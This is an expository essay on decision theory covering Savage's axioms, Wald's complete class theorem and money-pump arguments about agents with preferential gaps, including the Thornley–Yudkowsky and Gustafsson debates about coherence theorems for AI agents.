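He regards a money pump that Ernest Adams published in 1962 as more serious, because it takes a fixed amount from the agent. In a version of it, number $n$ comes up with probability $1/2^{n+1}$. These probabilities add up to only 1/2, and the remaining half is spread evenly over all the numbers, which adds nothing to any one of them. For each $n$, someone offers the agent a gamble that pays $1/2^{n+1}$ for certain but costs 3/4 if number $n$ comes up. Each gamble has an expected value of $\frac{1}{4} \times 1/2^{n+1}$, so the agent wants any finite collection of them. But if it accepts them all, it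 receives 1/2 in total and pays 3/4 whichever number comes up, so it is certain to lose 1/4.

Finitely additive probabilities can also give a mixture of strictly dominated options a higher expected utility than any one of them. Suppose a player names a positive whole number $n$ and gets a utility of $1 - 1/n$, so that each number is strictly dominated by the next. A player who could draw uniformly from all these numbers would have an expected utility of 1, more than any single number gives, even though she would be certain to name a strictly dominated one. *There Ain't No Such Thing as a Free Equilibrium* (2026) studies games with equilibria of this sort. An equilibrium concept that guarantees every game an equilibrium can give each strictly dominated action probability zero, but in some games it must give the set of all such actions positive probability.

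### Savage's axioms and dominance

Savage's version of expected utility theory leads to finitely additive probabilities. Savage derived probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences over acts, using seven postulates. He counted every set of states as an event and every assignment of outcomes to states as an act. His postulates imply that any event with positive probability contains events of every lower probability. A single state has no smaller parts, so it must have probability zero.

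If the states can be listed, countable additivity would then give the whole list probability zero, so Savage's probabilities can't be countably additive in this case. *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (Wakker, 1993) gives an example in which the states are the fractions between 0 and 1, the probability of an interval is its length, and all of Savage's postulates hold. Wakker reaches the same conclusion about countable additivity for larger sets of states, assuming the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute.

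Shuo Li's post *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* takes the outcomes to be all the real numbers in some interval, with higher numbers being better. Li's dominance condition requires the agent to strictly prefer an act $x$ to an act $y$ whenever $x$ is at least as good as $y$ in every state and better throughout some event with positive probability. Li and Jingni Yang prove that no preferences over acts on a countably infinite set of states satisfy both this condition and Savage's seven postulates. They prove the same for uncountable sets of states under the axiom of constructibility, which is a stronger assumption than the continuum hypothesis.

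Despite its name, Li's Strict Dominance condition also covers cases in which $x$ only ties with $y$ in some states. It is narrower than weak dominance because an improvement confined to states of probability zero doesn't count, so the tie between f and g when state 2 has probability zero is not a counterexample to it.

The proof generalises the $1/n$ example. Li and Yang find an event $A$ that has positive probability but is made up of a sequence of pieces that each have probability zero. They start with an act that gives the same outcome everywhere and improve it slightly on each piece, with utility gains that shrink towards zero along the sequence. The first $N$ pieces contribute nothing to the expected utility. If the gain on each later piece is at most $\delta_N$, the whole improvement adds at most $P(A)\,\delta_N$, which shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. The improved act therefore ties with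 the original.

Most of this was already known. *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker 1993) showed that violations arise once the range of utilities contains an interval and the probability is, loosely speaking, "constructive". It also gave an example in which an act ties with one that is worse in every state. Li describes the earlier results as specific constructions and the new one as covering every probability that fits Savage's postulates. But Stinchcombe had noted in 1997 that his example on the whole numbers works for any finitely additive probability that can be divided finely enough. So for countable sets of states, Li's main addition seems to be that utility no longer has to be continuous. Li's more general claim about uncountable sets goes further, but it depends on the extra axiom.

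Li acknowledges that the result requires acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Wakker proved that strict dominance still holds when each act has only finitely many, and that an act that is worse in every state never has the higher expected utility. Li also notes that the result doesn't show that expected utility theory is wrong, or that a rational agent should be content with a dominated act.

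This last fact helps with a disagreement about exploitation. Wakker concludes that someone could make book against the agent, which means getting it to accept a sure loss. Li's post describes the failure as "not a money pump", although Li claims in a separate comment that a simple argument like Wakker's is available. The agent is indifferent between keeping the act that pays $1/n$ and swapping it for one that pays $1/(n+1)$, even though the swap would lose it something in every state. No added payment can make it strictly prefer the swap and still leave it worse off in every state. A single swap therefore exploits the agent only if it trades when indifferent. Adams's gambles are each strictly attractive, but he needs infinitely many of them.

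Countable additivity removes the problem. Suppose $x$ is better than $y$ throughout an event with positive probability. Divide that event according to whether the gain in utility is at least 1, between 1/2 and 1, between 1/3 and 1/2, and so on. If every part had probability zero, then by countable additivity the whole event would too. At least one part therefore has positive probability, so $x$ has strictly higher expected utility.

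Countable additivity usually requires leaving some sets of states without a probability, so the agent can't evaluate acts that depend on them. Li thinks this gives up the generality that made Savage's theory an argument about all possible choices. But Wakker notes that Savage allowed every set of states only to keep his presentation simple and saw no technical obstacle to using fewer, which makes the loss look smaller. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, is more guarded than Li's post. It presents the failure as conditional and lists countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom, and restrictions on the acts, outcomes or states as ways to block it.

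In the draw from the whole numbers, all the probability seems to lie beyond any particular number. Stinchcombe's own solution is to embed the numbers in a larger set of states with a countably additive probability. The acts that gave $1/n$ and zero then differ only on a set of states with probability zero. On this reading, they tie for the same reason that f and g tie when state 2 has probability zero.

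## Is every undominated policy an expected utility maximising one?

A policy that maximises expected utility is never weakly dominated if every state has positive probability. The converse, that every undominated policy maximises expected utility under some such probabilities, holds in finite problems if the agent can choose between policies at random. It can fail when there are infinitely many options, and it does not cover agents with preferential gaps.

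### Mixtures and Pearce's lemmas

Suppose there are two states and three options, with utilities (2, 2), (6, 0) and (0, 6). Neither (6, 0) nor (0, 6) dominates (2, 2), because each is worse in one state. But no belief about the states makes (2, 2) the best option. If state 1 has probability $p$, the other two options have expected utilities of $6p$ and $6(1-p)$, and the larger of these is always at least 3.

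If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between (6, 0) and (0, 6), it can get an expected utility of 3 in each state. This mixture strictly dominates (2, 2).

The converse is therefore false if only the three listed options count. A maximin agent without a coin would pick (2, 2), which none of the other options dominates, although it maximises expected utility under no belief. Counting mixtures removes this exception. In 1984 the economist David Pearce proved two lemmas for finite games, which Cheng and Börgers restate and generalise:

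- An option is strictly dominated, possibly by a mixture, if and only if it is best under no belief.
- An option is weakly dominated, possibly by a mixture, if and only if it is best under no belief that gives every state positive probability.

"Best" here includes tied for best, and a state is a combination of the other players' choices. With three or more players, the belief may have to include correlation between the others' choices.

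Pearce's proof used the theory of zero-sum games. In the game, an opponent picks the state and tries to stop the agent from gaining by giving up (2, 2). The opponent can't succeed, because the agent can toss a fair coin between (6, 0) and (0, 6), which gains 1 on average in both states. But if the option is (4, 4) instead, the opponent can toss a fair coin between the states, and then switching to (6, 0) or (0, 6) loses 1 on average. This means (4, 4) is best for an agent who believes the two states are equally likely. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, either the agent has a mixture of options that secures a gain, or the opponent has a mixture of states that prevents one.

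The option (4, 4) is best whenever $p$ is between 1/3 and 2/3. If it were worth (3, 3) instead, it would be best only at $p = 1/2$, where it would tie with (6, 0) and (0, 6). Cheng and Börgers call such an option redundant, because a mixture of the others matches it in every state. They prove that an option is uniquely best under some belief exactly when it is neither weakly dominated nor redundant. If no two options are identical, an agent can discard every weakly dominated or redundant option before it forms its beliefs and never lose any expected utility.

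### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald had reached a similar result in the 1940s. His agent observes some data before acting, so it chooses a policy that specifies an action for every possible observation. Statisticians call such a policy a decision rule, which is a narrower sense of the term than the one used here. A policy's payoff in a given state is the average payoff of its actions over the observations that might occur in that state.

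The walker with the barometer faces a problem of this kind. The barometer falls before 5/6 of rainy days and 1/4 of dry ones. The four policies have these payoffs:

| Policy | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Always leave it | 0 | 10 |
| Take it if the barometer falls, leave it if it rises | 4.17 | 8.75 |
| Leave it if the barometer falls, take it if it rises | 0.83 | 6.25 |

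Following the barometer strictly dominates doing the opposite. Every policy except doing the opposite is undominated, and each of these three is best for some probability of rain. Never taking the umbrella is best below about 23%, following the barometer is best from there to about 82%, and always taking the umbrella is best above that.

Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, states the general theorem that, with finitely many states, actions and observations, a policy is admissible if and only if it maximises expected utility under some prior that gives every state positive probability. A prior assigns each state a probability before any observation. Mixtures again count as policies.

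The name comes from the term "complete class", which means a set of policies such that, for every policy outside it, some member weakly dominates that policy. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved a slightly weaker property under what he called "some weak conditions". For any policy that is best under no prior, there is another that is best under some prior and at least as good in every state.

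An agent with a dominated policy would not necessarily do better by maximising expected utility with an arbitrary prior. Suppose an agent has been choosing (2, 2) and now adopts a prior that gives state 1 a probability of 0.9. It switches to (6, 0), which is undominated but worse than (2, 2) in state 2. Only some undominated policies dominate (2, 2). Rougier makes the same point about statisticians, who may reasonably keep using an inadmissible rule if they don't know which rule dominates it.

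### The proof with two states

We can plot each policy as a point, with its payoff in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its payoff in state 2 on the vertical. Mixtures of two policies lie on the straight line between them, so the policies and all their mixtures fill a convex polygon (one without dents). Let $v$ be an undominated point of the polygon.

1. The points that are better than $v$ in both states form a quadrant above and to the right of $v$. No point of the polygon lies in this quadrant, because any such point would dominate $v$.
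2. The polygon and the quadrant are both convex and do not overlap, so some straight line has the polygon on one side and the quadrant on the other. This is the separating hyperplane theorem; with three states the line becomes a plane, and with more states a hyperplane. The line passes through $v$, because $v$ belongs to the polygon and is also the corner of the quadrant.
3. Write the line as $w_1 x + w_2 y = c$, with the quadrant on the side where the sum is at least $c$. Neither weight can be negative. The quadrant extends upwards and to the right without limit, so a negative weight would push the sum below $c$ somewhere inside it.
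4. Divide both weights and $c$ by $w_1 + w_2$. The weights now add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. The sum equals $c$ at $v$ and is at most $c$ everywhere else in the polygon, so $v$ maximises expected utility.

With weights of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, the policy of following the barometer scores highest, with 6 against 5, 4 and 3 for the others.

These steps allow one of the weights to be zero. Suppose the line is vertical, so that state 2 has weight zero and $v$ has the highest payoff in state 1. Since $v$ is undominated, any corner of the polygon with a higher payoff in state 2 must have a lower payoff in state 1. For each such corner, divide what the agent would lose in state 1 by what it would gain in state 2. There are only finitely many corners, so the smallest of these ratios is above zero. We can therefore tilt the line slightly, and $v$ is still best as long as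 $w_2/w_1$ is positive and no larger than the smallest ratio.

When the options are (6, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 6), moving from (6, 0) to (4, 4) loses 2 in state 1 and gains 4 in state 2, a ratio of 1/2. Moving from (6, 0) to (0, 6) loses 6 and gains 6, a ratio of 1. The smaller ratio sets the limit, so (6, 0) is best as long as state 2 is at most half as probable as state 1, which means state 2 has a probability of at most 1/3.

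### When a probability has to be zero

The last step of the proof fails if the payoff points form a disc. In a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), the point (1, 0) is undominated because every other point has a lower payoff in state 1. It maximises expected utility if state 2 has probability zero. But if that probability is 0.1, (1, 0) has an expected utility of 0.9, while (0.99, 0.14), which is also in the disc, has 0.905.

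For any positive probability of state 2, however small, a short enough move up the edge of the disc raises expected utility. Moving a short distance $t$ loses about $t^2/2$ in state 1 and gains about $t$ in state 2, so the ratio of loss to gain is about $t/2$, which approaches zero as $t$ shrinks.

For example, suppose a farmer divides a field between a crop that grows only in dry years and another that grows only in wet ones. If a share $x$ of the field goes to the first crop, her utility is $\sqrt{x}$ in a dry year and $\sqrt{1-x}$ in a wet one, so her options all lie on the edge of the disc. Planting only the dry-year crop gives (1, 0). Moving 1% of the field to the other crop would lower her utility by 0.005 in a dry year and raise it by 0.1 in a wet one. Planting only the dry-year crop is undominated, but it maximises her expected utility only if she is certain that the year will be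 dry.

If the field instead consists of 10,000 plots that she can't subdivide, the smallest possible change loses 0.00005 in a dry year and gains 0.01 in a wet one. Planting only the dry-year crop is then best if the probability of a wet year is below about 0.5%.

Rougier's proof does not account for this difference. To show that every weight is positive, he argues only that improving an admissible point in any one state, even slightly, would take it outside the set of available points. That is also true of (1, 0) in the disc, where one weight must be zero. His theorem is correct for finite problems, but proving it requires an argument like the one about corners.

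Thornley says that, by the complete class theorem, a policy is undominated "if and only if" it maximises expected utility under probabilities that are all positive. With finitely many states, the "if" half holds even when the set of payoffs is a disc. The "only if" half requires a finite set of basic options, or some other condition that gives the set of payoffs flat sides and corners. This correction is small, and his argument about preferential gaps doesn't depend on it.

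Letting the agent use more than one prior is one way to cover the disc. Li and Meeden (1994), in *A Minimal Complete Class Theorem for Decision Problems*, analyse problems with finitely many states using stepwise Bayes procedures, in which a second prior breaks ties under the first. With two states, two priors are enough to describe every undominated policy. If the first prior must give state 1 probability 1, an undominated policy has the highest payoff in state 1 and, among policies that tie there, the highest payoff in state 2.

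With infinitely many states, there may be no suitable prior. Suppose someone measures a quantity with an instrument whose errors follow a bell curve, and the penalty for an estimate is the square of its error. Reporting the instrument's reading is undominated, but no ordinary prior makes it the best policy. The weights that do make it best are spread evenly over the whole number line, so their total is infinite, and statisticians call them an improper prior.

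### Several problems at once

Wald's theorem applies to complete policies, and choices that are undominated in separate problems can be dominated when taken together. Suppose a maximin agent faces two problems that depend on the same unknown state, and its total utility is the sum of its utilities in the two. It can choose (6, 0) or (0, 6) in the first problem and (6, 0) or (0, 2) in the second, and it can randomise in both.

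If the agent considers the problems separately, it mixes evenly in the first and gets (3, 3). In the second, it takes (6, 0) with probability 1/4 and (0, 2) with probability 3/4, and gets (1.5, 1.5). Each choice is undominated in its own problem and maximises expected utility under some belief. But the first choice requires state 1 to have probability 1/2 and the second requires 1/4, so no single belief supports both. Together the two choices give (4.5, 4.5). The agent could have got 6 in either state, without randomising, by taking (0, 6) in the first problem and (6, 0) in the second.

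A maximin agent that considers both problems as one also picks this policy, because no policy has a better worst case. An expected utility maximiser that gives state 1 any probability between 1/4 and 1/2 picks it too. Kuzmics (2017) argues more generally, in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that don't fit expected utility theory and still always choose as if maximising expected utility. According to Kuzmics, this is true even of Wald's minimax rule, which is maximin applied to losses.

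The probabilities in the theorem therefore need not be the agent's beliefs. They give the slope of a line that touches the set of payoffs at the chosen point. Cheng and Börgers note that the same mathematics applies if the two axes stand for two people instead of two states. The weights are then the importance a planner gives to each person's welfare, rather than beliefs.

### What the payoffs already assume

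The proof starts by giving each policy one real number per state, which assumes that the ranking of results is complete. This assumption excludes an agent with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. The ranking of whole policies can still be incomplete, since comparing state by state leaves (6, 0) and (0, 6) unranked, and the agent may choose either.

Thornley identifies Completeness and Transitivity as assumptions of the theorem, but the use of mixtures also requires Continuity and Independence. The mixture of (6, 0) and (0, 6) is worth 3 in each state only because the agent values a coin toss between 6 and 0 at their average. If the numbers were dollars, an agent could sensibly prefer a certain $2 to an even chance of $6 or nothing, and would then have no reason to regard (2, 2) as dominated. The numbers must therefore be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which is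 why the two extra assumptions are needed. Wald's theorem adds probabilities for the states to an agent that already follows expected utility theory when the probabilities are known.

### Yudkowsky's challenge to Thornley

In his post, Thornley argues that none of the "coherence theorems" cited by writers on AI safety supports their common claim that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if it can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser. The complete class theorem probably comes closest, since it concerns dominated policies and yields both probabilities and a choice that maximises expected utility. Thornley objects that it doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

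Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Thornley criticises, replied with his own arguments for the missing axioms. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, he said, he can charge it a penny for each trade around the cycle until it has what it started with and is three pennies poorer. If an agent has no preference between two goods, he can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete such a cycle, and he expects the agent not to object. He argued that combining these arguments with the complete class theorem gives a coherence theorem.

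Thornley answered that the first trick only rules out cycles. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, violates Transitivity without having a cycle. Against the second trick, he said that an agent with gaps can refuse any option that it strictly disprefers to one it turned down earlier. (Whether such a refusal is enough to protect the agent is a question about money pumps, not about Wald's theorem.)

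Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of how such an agent escapes the theorem's conclusion, and said he cared about domination, not representability. When Thornley repeated that the theorem assumes Completeness, Yudkowsky compared this to pointing out that the theorem doesn't apply to a rock, which has no preferences. He wanted an example of a powerful agent, with its preferences and choices spelled out, that nobody could view as a maximiser and that still wasn't dominated.

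Thornley replied that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. His own example was an agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. He explained that the proof breaks down for this agent because, without Completeness, it has no real-valued utility function. Its policy therefore can't be plotted as a point, so there is no separating line from which to derive probabilities.

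This explanation shows that the standard proof fails for agents with gaps, but a different proof might still establish the conclusion for them. The explanation also lists the agent's preferences without describing any choices. Yudkowsky responded by asking what the agent does after a couple of different observations, so that one could see it was "incoherent yet not dominated".

Suppose an agent sees a light that is either red or green. On red, it can have the egg with a dollar or the album, and on green, it can have the egg alone or the album. Its policy is to take the album on red and the egg on green. No utility function that ranks the egg with a dollar above the egg alone makes both choices best, because the album would need at least as much utility as the egg with a dollar and no more than the egg alone. Yet on either colour, the agent has no strict preference for the option it turns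 down. Judged state by state, the policy is therefore undominated but doesn't maximise expected utility, so the converse fails for agents with gaps.

Yudkowsky's comparison with the rock still applies here to some extent. The policy is undominated partly because gaps make it hard for any policy to dominate another, and an agent with gaps between all its options could do anything without being dominated. Thornley's agents do have some preferences they can act on, such as preferring the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. But being undominated state by state means less for them than for an agent with complete preferences. It may also not be enough once the agent assigns probabilities to the two colours, because there is a version of the separation argument for sets of utility functions.

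If its premises were true, Yudkowsky's own argument would avoid Thornley's objection that Wald's theorem assumes Completeness, because it would show that every agent with a preferential gap can be led into a dominated strategy. But the argument requires the agent to accept every swap he offers across a gap, and an agent can have no preference against a swap without being disposed to accept it every time.

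## Does a preferential gap lead an agent into a dominated strategy?

An agent with a preferential gap can end up with a dominated result if it picks at random whenever it has no preference. It can always avoid this by comparing whole plans, and doing so never requires it to reject something it strictly prefers. Critics object that the agent must then take account of options it no longer has, and doubt that it has any reason to do so. Both sides discuss agents that know in advance every choice they will face, which real agents often don't.

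### Two money pumps

Let A be the Fabergé egg, A+ the egg plus a dollar, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the wedding album. The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but it has a preferential gap between B and each version of the egg.

In the souring pump, the agent starts with A. It can keep A, or move on to a choice between A− and B. It has no preference between A and B, so it might move on. It has no preference between A− and B either, so it might then take A−, paying a dollar for an egg it could have kept for free. Thornley credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

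In the sweetening pump, the agent again starts with A. It can keep A or swap it for B. If it swaps, it can then keep B or swap B for A+. If it keeps A at the start, it misses A+, which it strictly prefers to A.

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it has no preference. In the souring pump, it gets a dominated result only if both tosses go the wrong way, which happens with probability 1/4. In the sweetening pump, one such toss is enough, so the probability is 1/2.

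The AI safety writer John Wentworth proposed that an agent with preferential gaps should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This rule works in the souring pump, where the agent keeps A. But Thornley points out that it fails in the sweetening pump. The agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so it never makes the first swap and can't make the second.

An expected utility maximiser that gives A and B equal utility avoids dominated strategies in both pumps. It prefers B to A−, so it never takes A−. It prefers A+ to both A and B, so it makes both swaps in the sweetening pump. An agent that follows Thornley's Caprice Rule also avoids dominated strategies in both pumps. It rules out every plan whose result it strictly disprefers to the result of another available plan, and chooses freely among the rest.

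| Rule | Results in the souring pump | Chance of a dominated result | Results in the sweetening pump | Chance of a dominated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin across gaps | A, B or A− | 1/4 | A, B or A+ | 1/2 |
| Trade only for something strictly preferred | A | 0 | A | 1 |
| Caprice Rule | A or B | 0 | B or A+ | 0 |
| Maximise utility, with A equal to B | A or B | 0 | A+ | 0 |

The last two rules differ in the sweetening pump, where the maximiser always gets A+ and an agent that follows the Caprice Rule may end up with the album. The maximiser would count the album as a loss of one dollar, but the agent with the gap would not.

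### Remembering what one turned down

In his original post, Thornley suggested a simpler policy. If the agent has turned down some option X, it never later chooses anything it strictly disprefers to X. In the souring pump, an agent that moves on has turned down A, so it can't take A− and has to take B.

Thornley argued that this policy never makes the agent choose against a strict preference. He assumed that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and reaches a choice between P and Q, and the policy rules out P because the agent disprefers P to A. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if the agent preferred P to Q. But then, by transitivity, it would disprefer both P and Q to A, so with foresight it would have kept A. Thornley says the proof extends easily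 to larger trees.

He also claimed that the policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for Completeness. The sweetening pump is a counterexample if one takes his wording literally. An agent that keeps A at the start has not previously turned down A+, so the policy allows it to keep A. If it decides by coin toss at that point, its chance of a dominated result is still 1/2. The agent also needs a forward-looking policy of never settling for one thing if it could later get something it strictly prefers.

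Uncertainty causes a different problem. Suppose an agent turns down $10 for a gamble that pays $30 or $1 with equal probability. It gets $1, and someone then offers to replace this with $9. The original policy forbids the agent from either taking the $9 or keeping the $1, because both are worse than the $10 it turned down, so the agent has no permitted option.

When a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley amended the policy so that it applies only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the option. Under the amended policy, the agent can take the $9.

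Read literally, though, the amendment allows too much. If someone tosses a coin between the two choices in the souring pump, some uncertainty has been resolved, so the agent is again allowed to take A−, even though the coin has nothing to do with the egg or the album. The commenter's suggestion seems better. The agent would first use its current preferences to rule out whatever options it can, and consult the past only to choose among those that remain. It would then take $9 over $1 and still refuse A− after an irrelevant coin toss.

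### The Caprice Rule

Thornley later stated the Caprice Rule, which he named after Brian Weatherson's rule for agents with several probability functions. Thornley's rule represents an agent with preferential gaps by a set of utility functions. The agent must not make a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result at least as good by every function in the set and better by at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

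For example, suppose both of an agent's utility functions give the egg 10 and each dollar 1, but one gives the album 5 and the other gives it 15. In the souring pump, A− scores 9 and A scores 10 on both functions, so the rule excludes A−. The album scores 5 and 15, so the rule excludes neither the album nor A. In the sweetening pump, A+ scores 11 on both functions, so the rule excludes A but not the album.

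If the tree is finite and contains no chance events, one can prove in three steps that the rule always leaves the agent something to do and never conflicts with its strict preferences:

1. Start with any available result. If the agent strictly prefers another available result, switch to that one, and repeat. Transitivity means that this search can never return to a result it has left, so it must stop at some result R that no other available result beats.
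2. Let the agent follow a plan that leads to R. At every point along the way, the results that it can still reach are among those it could reach at the start. It therefore doesn't strictly prefer any of them to R.
3. The agent can therefore carry out the plan without ever choosing against a strict preference, and since nothing beats R, the plan isn't dominated.

The agent can take any step that leaves some unbeaten result within reach and decide between the unbeaten results later, so it doesn't have to commit to R at the start. Both halves of the simpler policy follow, because an unbeaten result is no worse than anything the agent turned down earlier or could still get later.

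The rule requires memory. In the souring pump, an agent that has forgotten A has no reason to choose the album over A−. A commenter on Thornley's post urged him to account for the memory this takes and to ask whether the agent could put it to better use. A maximiser that values A and B equally can safely forget A, because it prefers B to A− anyway. In a tree with two choices, an agent with gaps has very little to remember, but in a long series of trades it would have to keep a record of the best things it had given up.

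### A pump that forces the agent to pay

Gustafsson doesn't think the souring pump is a good way to exploit anyone, because the agent might take the album, and the exploiter would then only have swapped an album for an egg. He therefore constructs a pump in which, he argues, a rational agent with a preferential gap has to pay.

His argument relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. Once the agent in the souring pump has given up A, the fact that it could have kept A is irrelevant. Since it has no preference between A− and B, it may rationally take either.

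Gustafsson adds three assumptions:

- It is irrational to move on from A and then take A−.
- If a sequence of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, although it may depend on what the agent expects to choose.

Decision-Tree Separability implies that taking A− can't be the irrational choice, so moving on must be. The last assumption implies that moving on is irrational even if the agent will take the album. Gustafsson concludes that the agent must keep A whenever the alternative is a choice between a worse version of A and something it doesn't strictly prefer to that version.

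This precaution protects the agent in the souring pump. Gustafsson also describes a broader form, which favours an option that might turn out better than the alternative and can't turn out worse. The broader form also protects the agent in the sweetening pump, because swapping the egg for the album leads to either B or A+, and neither is worse than A.

But an exploiter can take advantage of the precaution. Suppose the agent has the egg and knows it will get up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the dealings.

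| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, minus $1 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | The egg, minus $2 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | The album | Offer 4 |
| 4 | The album, minus $1 | The egg, for free |

The agent's gap is wide enough that taking two dollars off the egg or one dollar off the album doesn't create a preference. The agent reasons backwards:

- At offer 4, it has no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar, so it might choose either.
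- At offer 3, it can have the album now. If it refuses, it may end up with the album minus a dollar, which is worse, or with the egg, which it doesn't prefer even to the album minus a dollar. The precaution tells it to accept.
- At offer 2, it therefore has a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album. It has no preference, so it might choose either.
- At offer 1, it can have the egg minus $1. If it refuses, it may end up with the egg minus $2, which is worse, or with the album, which it doesn't prefer even to the egg minus $2. The precaution tells it to accept.

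The agent therefore pays a dollar for an egg that it could have kept for free by refusing all four offers.

One might object that this agent trusts itself too much. If it ought to accept offer 1, it would see offer 4 only after making a mistake, and it might then make others. Gustafsson answers with a proof by contradiction that assumes rational choice only at points the agent can reach without choosing irrationally. The agent can't reach offer 4 this way, because the reasoning above would then apply there and make refusing offer 3 irrational. If it could reach offer 3 this way, it would accept the album there. Both answers to offer 2 would then be rational, and the precaution would make refusing offer 1 irrational. If it could get no further than offer 2, it would have to accept that offer and pay $2, so it should have accepted offer 1 and paid $1. Refusing offer 1 is therefore irrational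 in every case.

To get from this pump to Completeness, Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they force an agent to be irrational in any possible one, so it doesn't matter whether anyone will ever make these four offers. He also assumes that if a gap can remain when one of the two options is made slightly worse, it can remain when the other is instead. His money pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all depend on this argument because they assume Completeness.

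An agent that follows the Caprice Rule doesn't pay, because it excludes the three of the five possible results that cost money. That leaves the egg and the album. The agent refuses offers 1 and 2, and then either accepts offer 3 or refuses both remaining offers. If it gets to offer 4, it keeps the egg, though it has no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar. If it had faced only that choice, with no earlier offers, it might have taken the album minus a dollar. Its choice between the same two options can therefore depend on earlier offers, which violates Decision-Tree Separability.

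### Is there a reason to stick to the plan?

Gustafsson considers several ways of sticking to a plan and rejects them all. The Caprice Rule most resembles the one he calls the Conservative Approach, on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He grants that this approach would block his money pump if rationality required it, and that it escapes his main objection to resolute choice because the agent never has to choose against its preferences.

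Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to keep to the plan. Suppose it planned to keep the egg and has reached offer 4. Even when it made the plan, it didn't prefer the egg to the album minus a dollar. It ruled out paying for the album only because it could get the album for free at offer 3, and that offer is gone. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking the album now. That would make refusing offer 3 look irrational, but he regards what the agent gave up there as a sunk cost.

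The charge of honouring sunk costs seems weaker here than usual. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive gives up an evening they would have enjoyed more, whereas an agent that keeps the egg at offer 4 gives up nothing it prefers. Gustafsson can still say that the past gives the agent no reason to keep the egg, but by his own principles the agent doesn't need one, since both choices are rational.

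This makes Gustafsson's verdict on offer 1 odd. An agent that reliably follows the Caprice Rule refuses to pay a dollar to protect itself against its own later choices, and it ends up with either the egg or the album at no cost. Gustafsson has to call that refusal irrational because the agent could rationally have chosen badly later, even though it never does.

Gustafsson anticipates a version of this objection. If an agent is certain, at the first choice in the souring pump, that it will break the later tie in favour of the album, it seems to need no precaution. Gustafsson replies that his argument makes no assumptions about what the agent believes, so its premises should be no less plausible when the agent is certain. He suspects that the objection is appealing because it assumes that departing from the tie-breaking rule would be irrational, an assumption that contradicts Decision-Tree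 Separability.

His reply is not fully convincing. An agent that has taken the album in a thousand such cases might move on from A because it expects to take the album again, and then unexpectedly take A−. The result is bad, but moving on does not seem irrational, because the agent had every reason to expect that it would take the album. One can therefore accept Decision-Tree Separability and still doubt that every such sequence contains an irrational choice.

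Thornley replies that Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires complete preferences, whereas the writers Thornley criticises want to predict that advanced artificial agents will have them. For that prediction to follow, past options must be irrelevant to what is rational and also have no effect on what these agents do. Thornley finds the second condition easy to doubt, because an agent that takes past options into account protects itself against these pumps and never has to act against its preferences.

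Thornley's reply seems right. If an agent is disposed to follow the Caprice Rule, its gaps don't lead it into a dominated strategy in a tree that it knows, whether or not its reasons for following the rule are good. But the reply doesn't show that agents with gaps will have this disposition, and an agent that tosses a coin whenever it has a gap between options can still end up following a dominated strategy.

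Another commenter on Thornley's post observed that any agent, even one with cyclic preferences, can avoid money pumps by refusing to complete them. But an agent with cyclic preferences may have to choose against a strict preference to do so, which an agent with a gap never has to do. Gustafsson's main pump against cycles is an example. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. It can pay a small sum to keep A. If it refuses, it can swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, it can swap A for C. To keep A for free, it has to refuse C at the end, although it strictly prefers C to A.

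### Petersen's theorems

Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with preferential gaps play dominated strategies. In reply, Petersen (2023) gives a more general defence of these agents in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen calls a money pump forcing if the agent's preferences compel it to accept a sure loss, and non-forcing if they merely permit the loss. An agent that is immune to both kinds is "invulnerable".

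The theorems assume a condition weaker than transitivity, called Suzumura consistency after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. The agent's preferences must contain no cycle in which it weakly prefers each item to the next and strictly prefers at least one item to the next. This condition holds exactly when the preferences have a transitive completion. The agent with the egg and the album satisfies it.

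Such an agent can rule out options by a method that Petersen takes from the philosopher Richard Bradley. It first discards every option for which it strictly prefers an available alternative. It then discards any option that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeats this step until no more options qualify. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C, but has a gap between A and C. It discards B and then C. If its preferences are transitive, the second step removes nothing new, because an agent that prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C must also prefer A to C, so it already discards C in the first step.

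Petersen's first theorem is that an agent that chooses this way is immune to forcing pumps when there is no uncertainty, even if it never looks ahead. Such a pump would need a chain of preferences that leads back to something worse than the starting point, and the condition on cycles rules out such a chain.

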